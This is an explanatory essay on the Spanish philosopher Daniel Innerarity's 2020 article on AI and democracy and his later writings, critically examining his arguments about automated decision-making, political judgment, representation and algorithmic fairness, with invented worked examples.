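# Daniel Innerarity's 2020 article on the impact of artificial intelligence on democracy

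## The article, its author and the question it asks

"El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la democracia" ("The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy") is a 2020 article by the Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity. He asks how far a society can let software make decisions that bind all its members and still govern itself.

The article is on pages 87 to 103 of the Spanish parliament's journal, the *Revista de las Cortes Generales*, in issue 109, for the second half of 2020. Acosta Yparraguirre (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial y el fin del Estado Constitucional y la Democracia*, cites it with the digital object identifier (DOI) 10.33426/rcg/2020/109/1438.

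Parliament has published the journal since 1984. Latindex, a catalogue of Latin American and Iberian periodicals, lists the journal's fields as constitutional and parliamentary law, sociology, history and political theory. The ISSN Portal's *Revista de las Cortes Generales (Internet)* (2019), a library record, classifies it under public, constitutional and administrative law. Its readers are probably lawyers, officials and scholars who know how a bill becomes law and may know little about machine learning. They also have a stake in the answer, because if software could settle what a society should do, that society could do without a parliament.

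### A theory of complex democracy

Innerarity came to AI from democratic theory. In the book *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* ("A theory of complex democracy"), published in January 2020, Innerarity (2020) argues that simplicity is the main threat to democracy, ahead of violence, corruption or inefficiency.

He is partly describing a fault in theory. Ideas such as sovereignty, legitimacy and representation took shape in societies that were fairly uniform and, compared with ours, technically primitive. He quotes Rousseau, who wrote in 1772 that small states prosper because their rulers can see for themselves what is going wrong and watch their orders take effect. A finance minister cannot observe a bond market that way. Innerarity similarly criticizes John Stuart Mill for treating society as the sum of its individuals, which left no room for effects that arise only when people interact.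 The rest of the fault lies in practice, where politicians simplify on purpose because blaming a culprit or promising a wall wins more votes than talking about limits and shared responsibility.

Innerarity thinks the result is a split between technocrats, who care whether things work, and populists, who care only how things ought to work. Political scientists say a government has input legitimacy when people accept it because they take part in its decisions, and output legitimacy when they accept it because its results are good. Innerarity holds that a government needs both. In his view, efficiency and democracy both suffer when leaders ignore complexity and govern badly, or when they follow only technical criteria and forget that they owe citizens a justification.

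Innerarity's remedy is to make democracy more complex, and his best illustration is the European Union. He argues that its member states already had a democratic problem before they built common institutions, because each was taking decisions that affected its neighbours and none could secure certain common goods alone. He sees European institutions as an imperfect response to that problem, whereas critics often fault the Union for failing to reproduce, on a larger scale, the democracy that supposedly works inside its member states.

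One worry is that a system with more levels and procedures is harder for citizens to follow, and people can hardly control what they cannot follow. Innerarity accepts that a theory of democracy has to be intelligible as well as true, but that does not make a multi-level system easier to understand. The other worry is that if modern societies are too complex for the old ways of deciding, someone will conclude that they need AI to make decisions. Innerarity anticipates this, and writes that if democracies cannot govern things like algorithms, climate change and financial products, democrats will have no argument left against people who promise efficiency without democracy.

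Innerarity had not yet worked out his reply. In the book's preface, dated August 2019, he says that it barely sketches digitalization, robotization and AI, and that he expects to continue his project because of them. He then published the article in the parliamentary journal and took up a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. In the acknowledgements to his later book on the subject, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity (2025) says he wrote most of it while holding that chair, over the four years to November 2024.

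### What AI meant in government in 2020

Readers today need to set chatbots aside, because the article came out two years before ChatGPT. When people discussed AI in government in 2020, they mostly meant systems that score, predict or recommend, such as software that rates loan applicants, estimates whether an offender will reoffend, or picks which files an official should open first.

The Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, which discusses events up to late 2018, gives a fair picture of the period. Algorithms already helped to determine who got insurance, mortgages and credit, which job applicants were considered, and how long some offenders spent in prison. The article cites a figure that 72% of résumés were never read by a person. It predicted that governments would use software to manage water supplies and traffic, monitor tax compliance and administer benefits.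 Programs already produced political text and may have written around a fifth of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, but most could produce little beyond slogans.

All of this counts as automated decision-making, which covers any procedure in which software prepares, recommends or takes a decision that a person would otherwise take. The definition is deliberately wide, so it includes a judge reading a risk score before passing sentence, even though the judge still signs the order. A state's use of data and automated decision-making to carry out the tasks of government is usually called algorithmic governance. Innerarity was using that term before the article came out. In *Truth in algorithmic democracies*, published that April, Innerarity and Colomina (2020) expected datafication and algorithmic governance to settle the real challenge to democracy. Algocracy, which goes further,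 is a political order in which algorithms take or largely determine the decisions.

A welfare office might buy a program that ranks claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. If the program works well, fraud falls, honest people get their money sooner, and the government gains output legitimacy.

But someone had to decide how many honest claimants the office may delay to catch one cheat. No amount of data can determine that number, because people disagree about what they owe to the poor and to the taxpayer. Political judgment here means deciding what to aim at, and what to give up for it, when people disagree and information is incomplete. A techno-solutionist believes that political problems are technical problems with a computable answer, and so thinks that better software would eventually compute the right number of delayed claimants.

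Suppose next that a claimant wants to object. In a democracy, she can go to the member of parliament who voted for the scheme. Elected representatives act for citizens, interpret their interests and answer to them, and a ranking program does not answer to her in that sense. Representation is based on self-government, the principle that people bound by collective decisions also make them. Like any voter, the claimant makes the rule only indirectly, through people she can question and remove.

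Some writers would automate that link too. The Berggruen Institute's article cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's suggestion that AI systems might one day vote on citizens' behalf hundreds or thousands of times a day, guided by data about their lives and by values they had stated. Such a system might well have more information about a citizen's circumstances than her representative does. Innerarity's 2020 book tells the related story of Thomas Edison's first invention, a machine that let members of Congress vote from their seats by flicking a switch. Congress turned it down because it was so fast that it left too little time to deliberate.

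### "La decisión de Siri"

Innerarity had asked the question two years before the article, in a column published in *El País* on 9 October 2018. The column, *La decisión de Siri*, takes its title from Apple's voice assistant. An English version, "Siri's Decision", appeared in The Philosophical Salon.

The column opens with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who defined the state in *Leviathan* as an "automaton". Innerarity takes the word seriously because organizing a society politically means setting in motion processes, devices and procedures, which together make up the administrative technology we call bureaucracy. Democracy has therefore always had machinery, but people built it for nation states, hierarchies and an industrial economy. This is a problem because digital technology is decentralized and little constrained by borders.

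This is a good way to begin because it prevents a lazy contrast between a human politics of the past and a mechanical politics of the future. But it can also overstate the similarity between the two, since the parts of Hobbes's automaton were people, and a clerk can refuse an order, bend a rule or leak a file. When Innerarity reworked the column for the last part of a chapter in his 2020 book, he usefully added that cars and bureaucracies also constrain the people who use them, but that what used to be an occasional malfunction now looks like a possible mass loss of control over ourselves.

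Innerarity argues that enthusiasts and pessimists about technology both assume that its logic can replace the logic of politics. Enthusiasts expect technology to solve the problems that politics has failed to solve, while pessimists expect governments to lose control of society and decisions to escape democratic control. In his view, the two camps disagree only about whether this replacement is good or bad.

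This argument is neat but a little unfair to the pessimists, because "replace" can mean either that a machine does the job of politics or that it pushes politics aside and the job goes undone. Enthusiasts believe the first. A sensible pessimist need only believe the second, and Innerarity believes it too for much of the column. He warns that techno-authoritarianism may become more attractive as political failures accumulate. He observes that parliamentary control is no longer what it was before Twitter, and that democracy is slow and tied to a territory, while the new technologies are fast and work across borders. He also borrows the British writer Jamie Bartlett's picture of Siri going through our likes, purchases and contacts and then telling us how to vote. Siri wouldn't need to be good at politics for any of this to happen, as long as people listened to it.

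Innerarity also deals quickly with the practical question of antitrust law. He argues that it makes no sense against the big technology companies, because monopolies are supposed to harm consumers by raising prices, and Google and Facebook charge nothing. He sees the danger in their concentrated power, their hold on data and their control of public space. He may be right about the danger, but competition law has never dealt with prices alone. It also covers firms that shut out rivals or buy them up, which is one way power becomes concentrated.

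Innerarity writes that automating some decisions should, in principle, be a relief, and that it becomes a threat only if we surrender our sovereignty completely. He illustrates the difference with spelling correctors, which help us greatly but also lead us into some mistakes. A pessimist blames them for our bad writing, while an optimist uses the time to reread what he wrote. Innerarity concludes that politics is this rereading on a larger scale, "the institutionalization of a level of reflexivity", so that automated devices follow what we have decided a good common life is. He says Siri cannot make that decision for us, but can take our place "in everything else".

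The comparison makes the idea easy to understand, but it is also where the idea is most open to attack. A person who rereads her own letter knows what she meant to write and has the text in front of her. But the claimant at the welfare office may never learn that a program ranked her, and the citizens who are supposed to do the rereading do not agree on what the letter should say. Innerarity admits in the same column that democracies now depend on technologies we neither control nor fully understand, which makes the rereading much harder than spotting a misspelled word.

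"Everything else" is also a large concession, because it leaves nearly all of administration to machines as long as citizens choose the goals. Goals and administration probably can't be separated so cleanly. For example, deciding how many honest claimants an office may delay is a choice of goals, even though it looks like an administrative setting.

### Susskind's three developments

When Innerarity turned the column into a chapter of his 2020 book, he also added the claim that three things will change the politics of this century: increasingly intelligent systems, more integrated technology and a more quantified society. He repeats this claim almost word for word on page 20 of his 2025 book.

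The diagnosis closely matches the work of Jamie Susskind, a British barrister. The opening chapters of his *Future Politics* (2018) are titled "Increasingly Capable Systems", "Increasingly Integrated Technology" and "Increasingly Quantified Society". He had presented the same three developments in the Carnegie Council podcast *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* on 14 September 2018, a few weeks before the Siri column. The bibliography of Innerarity's chapter does not list Susskind, and page 20 of the 2025 book does not credit him. The diagnosis is best cited from the two books, with Susskind named as the earlier source, rather than from the article in the parliamentary journal.

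The Berggruen Institute's article describes three developments. Capable systems perform tasks that people used to think required a conscious, creative human. Integrated technology spreads beyond desktops and phones into streets, cars and household objects, until the line between cyberspace and ordinary space means little. A quantified society records data on much of what people once did and forgot. Each development adds to the power of whoever runs the systems. Data shows what people do, sensors and connected objects reach them where they live, and capable software acts on the data without waiting for an official. The article also assumes that general AI is far off ("we are not there yet—or even close") and advises planning for narrow tools, but that assumption has quickly become outdated.

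The resemblance continues in Innerarity's next sentence. LSE's 2018 announcement of a lecture by Susskind, *Future Politics*, describes the great debate of the last century as one about how much of collective life to leave to the state and how much to the market and civil society. It presents the question for the future as how far powerful digital systems should direct and control our lives, "and on what terms". In 2020 Innerarity draws the same contrast between state and market, then asks the same question about "powerful digital machines". By 2025 he had changed "machines" to "algorithmic procedures", which is closer to his own starting point in Hobbes because bureaucracies already run on procedures.

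Susskind's formula leaves the terms open. Innerarity adds a standard for the answer by asking how to combine the benefits of automation with the principles of self-government, which he calls the normative core of democratic organization. By that standard, a system could be accurate, cheap and popular and still fail if the people who live under its decisions had no part in making them.

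## The 2020 argument on automation, judgment and representation

If a society may automate its decisions only on terms compatible with self-government, it has to determine which decisions software can make. Innerarity does this with claims about automation, judgment and representation, which he repeated in several texts from around the time of the article.

Two of these texts date from 2020: the article on truth that he wrote with Colomina, and a philosophical paper, *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial* (Innerarity, 2020). Two more came out in 2022: a column for the Italian newspaper *la Repubblica*, *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* (Innerarity, 2022), and his lecture on AI and democracy in *Inteligencia artificial y política* (2022), a volume by Lazzarini, Quilici and colleagues from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. The reconstruction below rests on these and other related texts,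 not on the wording of the article in the parliamentary journal, so claims from 2022 are evidence of what he thought that year.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Modern societies are too complex to govern without automated help.
2. Citizens cannot control every automated step, but they can decide the framework and values within which those steps run.
3. The political part of a decision is the choice of ends, and calculating the best means does not settle it.
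4. A choice of ends is democratic only if it comes from a will that citizens form in public and that representatives answer for. Data about what people do is not such a will.

Therefore, software may prepare and carry out collective decisions, but a society that also lets software choose the goals no longer governs itself.

### Delegating without surrendering

In the Argentine lecture, Innerarity says that we need more technology and that it is naive to think we could cope with the world's complexity without it. He doubts that parliaments, ethics committees or universities could stop the spread of automated decisions, but he wants them to shape it. As in the Siri column, he rejects the idea that machines will simply replace politics. He expects people and machines to share the work.

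Innerarity makes his best case for delegation in another lecture, *Repensar conceptos, renovar la democracia*, with the example of a driver who sees an animal on the road and stamps on the brake. Anti-lock brakes partly override her, because braking that hard could make the car skid. Innerarity calls this an advance in collective intelligence rather than a loss of sovereignty, since people who know that they panic have built a device to protect them from themselves. He sees something similar in constitutions, which recognize the people as sovereign but limit when and how they can change the rules.

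This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that governing yourself means making every decision yourself, on the spot. But brakes are an easy case because the driver and the engineers both want the car to stop without skidding, so she gives up nothing she cares about. Governments often delegate decisions about which people want different things. If a welfare office's software overrules a clerk who thinks it delays too many honest claimants, it is enforcing someone else's view of what the office owes to claimants, rather than correcting a panicked reaction.

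Delegation therefore needs a condition, and Innerarity gives one in his 2022 column. He writes that as long as these processes are automatic "we cannot fully control them", but that we should design their framework and values so that we can still regard them as "a true result of our will". This improves on his 2018 column about Siri, where automation became a threat only if we surrendered our sovereignty completely. Hardly anyone does that. An agency might buy a scoring program, then stop reading most of the files, and after some years have no staff left who could read them. In April 2020, Innerarity and Colomina had already warned that transfers of self-government were under way without any shared governance of them.

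The condition is still incomplete, because people can mistakenly regard a result as their own will. Whether this matters depends on what people have to decide when they set a framework, which involves judgment.

### What is left after the data

Innerarity ends the Argentine lecture by defining politics as what we still have to decide once we have considered all the variables and it remains unclear what to do. He thinks a politician who ignored scientists and officials would be irresponsible, but that their advice cannot settle every decision. He thinks machines can never replace us in making the decisions that remain, or could do so only by greatly reducing the quality of our politics.

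He gives two reasons for this, which differ a lot in strength. One is that people are better than machines at deciding with little information. The 2020 paper on intelligence opens with a passage in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes judgment as the capacity to integrate a mass of changing, overlapping data that nobody could pin down and label one by one. In the lecture, Innerarity applies the same idea to marriage. When Spain introduced its divorce law, his mother was horrified to read that only half of marriages would survive. He told her that half was a rather high success rate, given how little time and information people put into the decision.

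It's a nice story, but it doesn't compare the couples with anything. Showing that people judge better than machines would require giving a machine the same scraps of information and seeing how it did. Innerarity also says in the lecture that a machine can't decide until it has examined every possibility, which is false. Programs that play Go examine only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and today's language models routinely act on vague and incomplete instructions. If the claim about judgment depended on what machines are bad at, it would weaken as models improved.

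Innerarity also asks what governing "well" could mean without some reference to ideology, in response to people who say they don't care whether the left or the right governs as long as it governs well. He accepts that more precise algorithms could make politics less ideological, and thinks that might be healthy in polarized countries, but he suspects that many who ask for this want to take the politics out of politics. In his 2020 book, he had already criticized leaders who maximize efficiency, usually economic efficiency, without asking by what standard of justice they call a result efficient, a question that faster computers don't help answer.

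### An illustration with two transport plans

Suppose a city can afford only one of two transport plans (the figures are invented). Plan A saves passengers 6 minutes a day on average, but only 1 minute in the poorest district. Plan B saves 4 minutes on average and 5 in the poorest district. The city's software ranks them with this formula:

Score = (1 − w) × average saving + w × saving in the poorest district

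The weight w ranges from 0, where the city considers only the average, to 1, where it considers only the poorest district.

| | Average saving | Saving in poorest district | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Plan B | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

Plan A scores higher when w is 0.2, but plan B does when w is 0.5. A's score is 6 − 5w and B's is 4 + w, so they are equal when w is 1/3. Compared with A, B saves 2 fewer minutes on the city average but 4 more in the poorest district. B therefore scores higher when a minute saved in that district counts for more than half as much as a minute saved on the average.

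Software can estimate all four savings from travel data. It might even find a plan C that saves 7 minutes on average and 6 in the poorest district. That plan would be better than the other two at every weight, so there would be no need to argue about w. Techno-solutionists are right about cases like that, since some political conflicts last only because nobody has found the better option.

Even if A and B are the best plans available, better data only moves the value of w at which their order flips. If a new forecast raises A's average saving to 6.5 minutes, that value rises from 0.33 to about 0.38, but the software still can't rank the plans until someone chooses w. Whoever wrote the formula had already decided to count minutes and ignore fares, and to single out the poorest district rather than, say, disabled passengers.

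The example supports Innerarity's claim that means do not settle ends, but it does not show that citizens should choose w, since a transport engineer or a dictator could also choose it. An argument based only on the need for human judgment would therefore be compatible with rule by human experts. Innerarity's argument is democratic because of his claim about representation, and it depends mostly on that claim.

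### A will formed in public

In the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln spoke of government "of the people, by the people, for the people." Innerarity says in the 2022 column that we need a new Gettysburg Address for the age of AI, because we no longer know what this formula means when machines take part in deciding. "By the people" is much harder than "for the people", which looks like the easy part because software could well pick the plan that makes most passengers better off.

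The Argentine lecture includes a rather good argument, contrary to Innerarity's view, for letting digital assistants vote for us. Siri and Alexa already track our behaviour and could also read every party's manifesto, which almost none of us do, so they might know us better than we know ourselves. Innerarity says the suggestion isn't silly, but raises three objections.

One concern is that services that give us what we want usually require us to give up some personal freedom. This is true of many services, but it seems the least important concern here, because a voting assistant could in principle run on a citizen's own device without sending data to anyone.

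A better objection is that the assistant replaces the explicit will of the citizen with the implicit will of the consumer. Innerarity thinks that parliaments do more than bargain over existing interests. A deputy may arrive with a fixed interest and find, in argument with others, that it was narrower than she thought, or that it can coexist with theirs. If so, the assistant cannot infer this new understanding of her interest from her past behaviour, because she forms it only during the argument.

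He also objects that data comes from the past. Many of us would be ashamed to watch the comedians we laughed at thirty years ago, because so much of their humour depended on contempt for women. If no government had acted and no feminists had fought since then, he argues, algorithms that kept learning from the old data would be far more sexist than they are now. A system that kept updating would have followed the change in taste, but only after people had started it, and Innerarity wants to protect people's ability to start such changes. He cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that the ability to begin something new distinguishes human beings.

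In their article on truth, Innerarity and Colomina describe democracy as a regime of opinion, which exists to make decisions with citizens' participation, not to arrive at the truth. They recall Arendt's phrase "the tyranny of truth" for the danger of forgetting this. This account of democracy answers a more radical opponent, who might say that w has a correct value, that a sufficiently wise machine could find it, and that discussion only gets in the way. On their view, even a correct weight would fall short of self-government if a machine imposed it. They also say that public debate needs reliable information. In the transport case, that means the city should get the minutes right and let people disagree about the weight.

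Not everyone will find that worrying. A passenger in the poorest district might reasonably prefer 5 minutes a day to a share in authorship. Innerarity's argument works only for people who already value participation for its own sake. He places self-government at the core of democracy, but that doesn't give the passenger a reason to agree.

Innerarity's picture of parliament is also flattering. Deputies often vote as their party tells them to, and many have made up their minds before the debate starts. He concedes in the lecture that politics today largely follows a consumer's logic, but says this is no reason to give up the idea that a citizen is more than a consumer. That is a fair defence of an ideal, but his comparison is less fair because it measures actual algorithms against an ideal parliament.

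### Could the software learn the weight?

The obvious reply to the transport example is that nobody has to choose w, because the software could learn it from citizens' preferences.

An automated system for planning transport might learn how much weight to give each district from people's behaviour, for instance from what they pay to travel faster. But people with more money pay more to save a minute, so the poorest district would get a low weight partly because it is poor. If few people there take the bus, the data also doesn't show whether they have no wish to travel or find the bus too slow to be worth taking. Treating behaviour as the people's will is a problem because behaviour reflects the options they had, and the plan is supposed to change those options.

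A fairer method is to ask people directly. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a weight of 0.2 and the other 40 want 0.6. The average is 0.36, just above 1/3, so plan B wins. If the city uses the majority's answer instead, the weight is 0.2 and plan A wins. Even if everyone answers honestly and the software makes no mistakes, the winner depends on the rule for combining the answers, which someone also has to choose.

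This doesn't defeat the proposal, because elections face the same regress: they also need a rule for combining votes, and different rules elect different people. Innerarity needs to show that parliaments handle the regress better. His most useful idea for this is the chain of accountability and legitimacy, described in the 2022 column, that connects power back to the people. A councillor who defends a weight of 0.2 in public can lose her seat over it, whereas one who takes the weight from a model can say that it came from the model. A later paper, *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* (Innerarity, 2023), starts from the related idea that democracy gives everyone an equal chance to influence the decisions that affect them. A weight learned from spending would not give them that equal chance.

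He can therefore accept a learned weight as evidence but not as a decision. The council could publish the 0.36, hear from people who think it too low, and then vote. It could also ask residents again after a public debate. The data would then record views formed in public, and his complaint about consumers would lose most of its force, though his demand that somebody answer for the result would remain. But if a council adopts the model's number every time without discussion, its decision is only a formality.

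### Who controls the framework?

This argument assumes that citizens understand the framework they set. Most of them will never understand the software, so it isn't obvious that controlling its framework amounts to self-government.

Voters don't need to understand every step to have control. Few could explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how anti-lock brakes work, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost control of either. For the transport plans, a resident needs to know that w exists, what raising it would do and who can change it, all of which she can learn in five minutes without reading any code.

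Many systems have no explicit w. A program that learns from thousands of past planning decisions may weigh the poorest district in a way that nobody wrote down. Innerarity notes in the 2022 column that the function that processes the data changes as a system learns, which makes the chain of accountability harder to trace. This is a serious difficulty for his own condition, because people can hardly design values into a framework if the values take shape during training.

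A partial solution is to judge the system by its choices. If a program ranks plan A above plan B, it is behaving as though w were below 1/3, however it works internally. An auditor could test it on many pairs of plans to narrow the range of possible values for w, and the council could then debate the result as if someone had chosen it. This works only if the program is fairly consistent and its owner allows the tests. Innerarity and Colomina complain that the big platforms know a great deal about their users, who know almost nothing about the algorithms, and add that abundant data does not guarantee democratic oversight. A city that rents its planning software from a company with trade secrets could end up in the same position as those users.

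Leaving the matter to individual consent wouldn't help much. The Argentine lecture begins with the point that data fits badly with the classical idea of property, because what I reveal about myself often reveals something about others. Genetic data is the clearest case. Innerarity concludes that we need a common policy on data more than a private market in it. The same reasoning applies to w, which no resident can set alone.

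In his lecture on renewing democracy, Innerarity argues that we should worry less about the virtues of our rulers and more about the design of our systems. He borrows a thought experiment in which a dozen monkeys take over the running of the Bank of England. If the bank is well designed, he says, its rules and procedures should stop the monkeys from doing great damage.

That is sensible advice about bad rulers, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about the framework. If a bank runs equally well whoever is in charge, replacing its leaders makes little difference, yet voters control public institutions mostly by replacing their leaders. Similarly, city planning software designed so that an incompetent mayor can't ruin it could also prevent a competent mayor with a mandate to help the poorest district from changing it.

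## How Innerarity developed the argument after 2020

In the texts from around 2020, Innerarity mostly asks on what terms a democracy may automate its decisions. One of his several reasons for limiting automation is that people decide better than machines when they know little. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) makes a much bolder version of this claim his main argument. He calls the limit on automation "less normative than epistemological", meaning that it comes more from what machines can know than from what we ought to let them do.

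### Why a machine could not do politics

The article takes up five pages of the journal *AI & Society*, and its reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. A political decision, as in the Argentine lecture, is one that the evidence leaves open. Its goals are vague or disputed, and a different choice would also be defensible.
2. To decide well in that situation, one has to grasp the context, see what is relevant and ask whether anyone has defined the problem correctly.
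3. Algorithms solve problems that someone has already defined and put into mathematical form. They cannot do what step 2 requires, and better data or faster computers will not change this.
4. So AI cannot take over the political part of politics without making it worse.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Innerarity's best support for that step is the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program needs a way to identify which of the countless facts about the world matter to its task. For example, a city's software might fill its buses as efficiently as possible, and then an epidemic makes full buses dangerous. Unless someone programmed the software to consider crowding, it will keep filling them. Innerarity thinks politics consists largely of dealing with events like this, which fit no standard prediction.

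His other arguments for step 3 are weaker. He says algorithms run on a logic of zeros and ones, the opposite of ambiguity. But a computer can store an ambiguous poem in zeros and ones, and the poem stays ambiguous. He also describes algorithms as "if… then" decision trees, which fits older rule-based programs much better than systems that learn from examples. Step 3 therefore depends on whether learning systems can pick out what is relevant, which only tests can settle.

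Innerarity then qualifies the word "impossibility". He writes that a take-over could happen in practice, but only as an "inappropriate substitution" that would lead to a series of bad decisions. He therefore concludes that the fear of AI taking over democracy and the hope of enormous benefits from it are both exaggerated.

The half about hope is reasonable as far as replacing politicians goes. If machines are bad at politics, putting them in charge won't improve it. But AI could still help citizens a great deal without replacing them, for example by finding a transport plan that is better for everyone. The half about fear doesn't follow. As with the Siri column, the problem is that governments can hand decisions to systems that make them badly, so the machines' incompetence is a reason to worry.

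The article also contains a better idea, which doesn't depend on what machines are bad at. Innerarity argues that pluralism, criticism and changes of government help a society protect itself from error. He writes, "Democracy exists because of not knowing." If that is right, even a very capable machine should face an opposition, because it could also be wrong and people would need to be free to say so.

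### Fair in which sense?

The same year, in *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*, Innerarity addressed the complaint that algorithms discriminate. He thinks the usual reply, that engineers should remove the bias, misunderstands learning systems, which need some assumptions about the world to learn anything. He also thinks it overrates people. We have a bias about biases, he says, when we suppose that adding more humans to a process will make it less biased. He borrows from the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai the point that the choice is between digital and human procedures, each with its own faults, and he accepts that the digital faults are sometimes easier to correct.

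A harder problem is that people who want fairness disagree about what it means. Quotas aim for equal results, while anonymous CVs aim for equal opportunity. Innerarity's main example is COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Its defenders say it is unbiased because people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Its critics say it treats black people more harshly because it more often wrongly rates them as risky.

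Both sides can be right, as a small example with invented figures shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A flag is equally reliable for both groups, since 70% of the people flagged in each go on to reoffend. The program also catches 70% of those who reoffend in each group. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. No programmer made a mistake, because when the groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, any program that keeps those two 70% figures equal must flag people who would not reoffend at different rates. Somebody must choose which kind of equality to give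 up, and Innerarity is right that this choice is political.

Innerarity compares the problem to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The comparison is loose, because Arrow's theorem is about rankings, not definitions of fairness. The theorem also applies to parliamentary votes as much as to software, so Innerarity needs deliberation to do something that adding up preferences cannot. He returns to his point that people revise their preferences when they argue with others. In Rousseau's terms, he thinks an algorithmic democracy would give us more of the will of all, a sum of private wishes, than of the general will, which citizens form together.

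The paper adds that machine learning needs an exactly stated goal, whereas politicians can often agree only because the goal stays a little unclear. Two parties might both vote for "fair" risk assessments while having different rows of the table in mind. Innerarity counts this as a reason to keep such questions away from algorithms. One could also draw the opposite conclusion. A vague law often passes the choice to officials who make it out of public view, and writing the software would at least force the parties to say what they mean.

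In the paper, Innerarity also softens the claim that algorithms can only pursue fixed goals. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticizes AI research for usually assuming perfect knowledge of the objective, although people's preferences are often not known at the start. Innerarity thinks that work on open, uncertain goals could bring computer science closer to deliberative theory. If that work succeeds, step 3 of the *AI & Society* article will need to be revised.

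### Advice to governments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, then asked him to assess how AI affects democracies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Innerarity (2024) had to say what states should do as well as what democracy is.

Innerarity begins with public debate. His whole argument depends on it, since the will that citizens form in public can't be much better than the debate that forms it. He thinks people focus on bots and election interference and overlook how the digital environment works. Anonymity encourages irresponsibility, the amount of news confuses people, and companies that call themselves neutral intermediaries decide what each user sees. He values fact-checkers but expects only limited results, because citizens argue less about facts than about how to interpret them.

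Innerarity compares governing with data to political representation. A politician claims to represent us, and we can dispute that claim, monitor how she acts on it and withdraw her mandate. People who govern with data also claim that the data represents what we are and want, so he thinks we should treat their claim with the same suspicion. He adds that power over data is very unequal. Almost everyone produces data, fewer organizations can store it, and a small group knows how to extract its value and therefore sets the rules.

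His recommendations include the following:

- Supervise AI systems before they cause harm, because large companies can easily pay fines and some damage is impossible to undo.
- Give parliamentary committees for the future the job of looking ahead, so that AI rules don't quickly become obsolete.
- Treat data as a public good more than as ordinary property, and build shared data stores and test environments for public bodies and companies.
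- Require labels on AI-generated products.
- Make automated decisions open to audit, explanation and challenge.
- Fund national strategies that cover digital literacy as well as economic modernization, and keep working towards global standards.

Most of this is sensible, and Innerarity argues well for acting before the damage is done. But he also writes that the people's sovereignty "can manifest as audits of algorithms", which seems to overstate what audits can do. The welfare claimant might learn from an audit why a program ranked her as a likely cheat, but she would still have no say in how many honest claimants the office may delay.

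### Bureaucracy and a double promise

The Siri column had described bureaucracy as a technology. Innerarity (2024) returned to this comparison that December in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, using it against people who object that automation removes the human element from government. He points out that officials invented standard procedures to remove that element, because human decisions were arbitrary and inconsistent. For example, a clerk who has to follow a rule can't favour a relative. *El gobierno de los algoritmos* (Innerarity, 2025), an essay from the following month, opens with the same point.

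Many worries about algorithms were first raised about bureaucracies. Digital systems are faster and cheaper, and they have data on whole populations where statisticians once had samples. Supporters of algorithmic governance also promise that it will be objective, free of ideology and prejudice, and that it will respect each person's wishes, a combination no bureaucracy could promise. Innerarity takes both promises seriously because a democracy benefits from measuring the effects of its policies and from knowing what people prefer.

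He objects to the promise of objectivity partly because algorithms often reproduce a society's prejudices, and partly because people trust them too readily. An automated decision looks neutral, so fewer people ask for a justification. As he had argued before, someone also still has to say what counts as a good decision. On personal wishes, he distinguishes what we want from what we want to want. Someone may watch videos until two in the morning and wish he didn't, but a system that learns from his behaviour will serve only his desire to watch.

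New York's system for assigning pupils to schools illustrates the limits of both promises. The city can satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, or it can aim for a balanced social mix in each school. As with the two transport plans, even with perfect knowledge of families' wishes or a neutral calculation, the city would still have to decide how much weight to give each aim. Innerarity concludes that the people affected have to debate that decision.

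He then argues that algorithmic governance is democratic only when the people have expressly authorized its goals and procedures in a political act. Very little government software would meet this condition if "the people" had to approve each program, so he presumably means authorization through representatives, but he doesn't say how specific it must be. A law that merely allows an agency to "use automated tools" would meet the condition as worded but leave the claimant no better off.

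He also corrects a weakness in the Siri column, in which citizens would choose the goals and machines would do nearly everything else. He now says that goals and means are different but influence each other, so measuring a policy's results can change what people want from it.

### From what machines know to who decides

At the end of the December 2024 article, Innerarity writes that the ultimate argument for democracy is "not epistemic but decisional". He argues that citizens' power to decide makes a decision legitimate, whether they use that power well or badly. Almost the same sentences about popular authorization appear in the earlier *AI & Society* article, so this is not quite a reversal, but there they support an argument about knowledge instead of forming the conclusion.

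Innerarity still asks whether automation is compatible with democracy, including in the December article, but he now puts more effort into explaining why no technology can free people from having to decide. This change of emphasis improves his case for democracy, which no longer depends on his weak claim about judgment. If citizens have a right to decide even when they decide badly, they keep that right even when a machine would decide better.

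The argument still has a gap. Innerarity says that laypeople should have the last word over experts because deciding is inevitable, but the need for a decision doesn't show that everybody should take part in it. An idea close to his own could fill the gap, namely that where knowledge runs out, expertise gives nobody a better claim to rule. This will convince someone who already believes that people are equals, but not someone who cares only about results. Innerarity now has less to offer the latter than before, because he has given up results as the final test.

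### The handover of decisions

By his 2025 book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity had settled on what he calls the fundamental problem of AI, which is that people are handing over more and more of their decisions to it. He thinks AI is no longer well described as a tool that humans use, because people are partly giving up their decisions and machines are starting to make their own. He asks who decides when nobody appears to.

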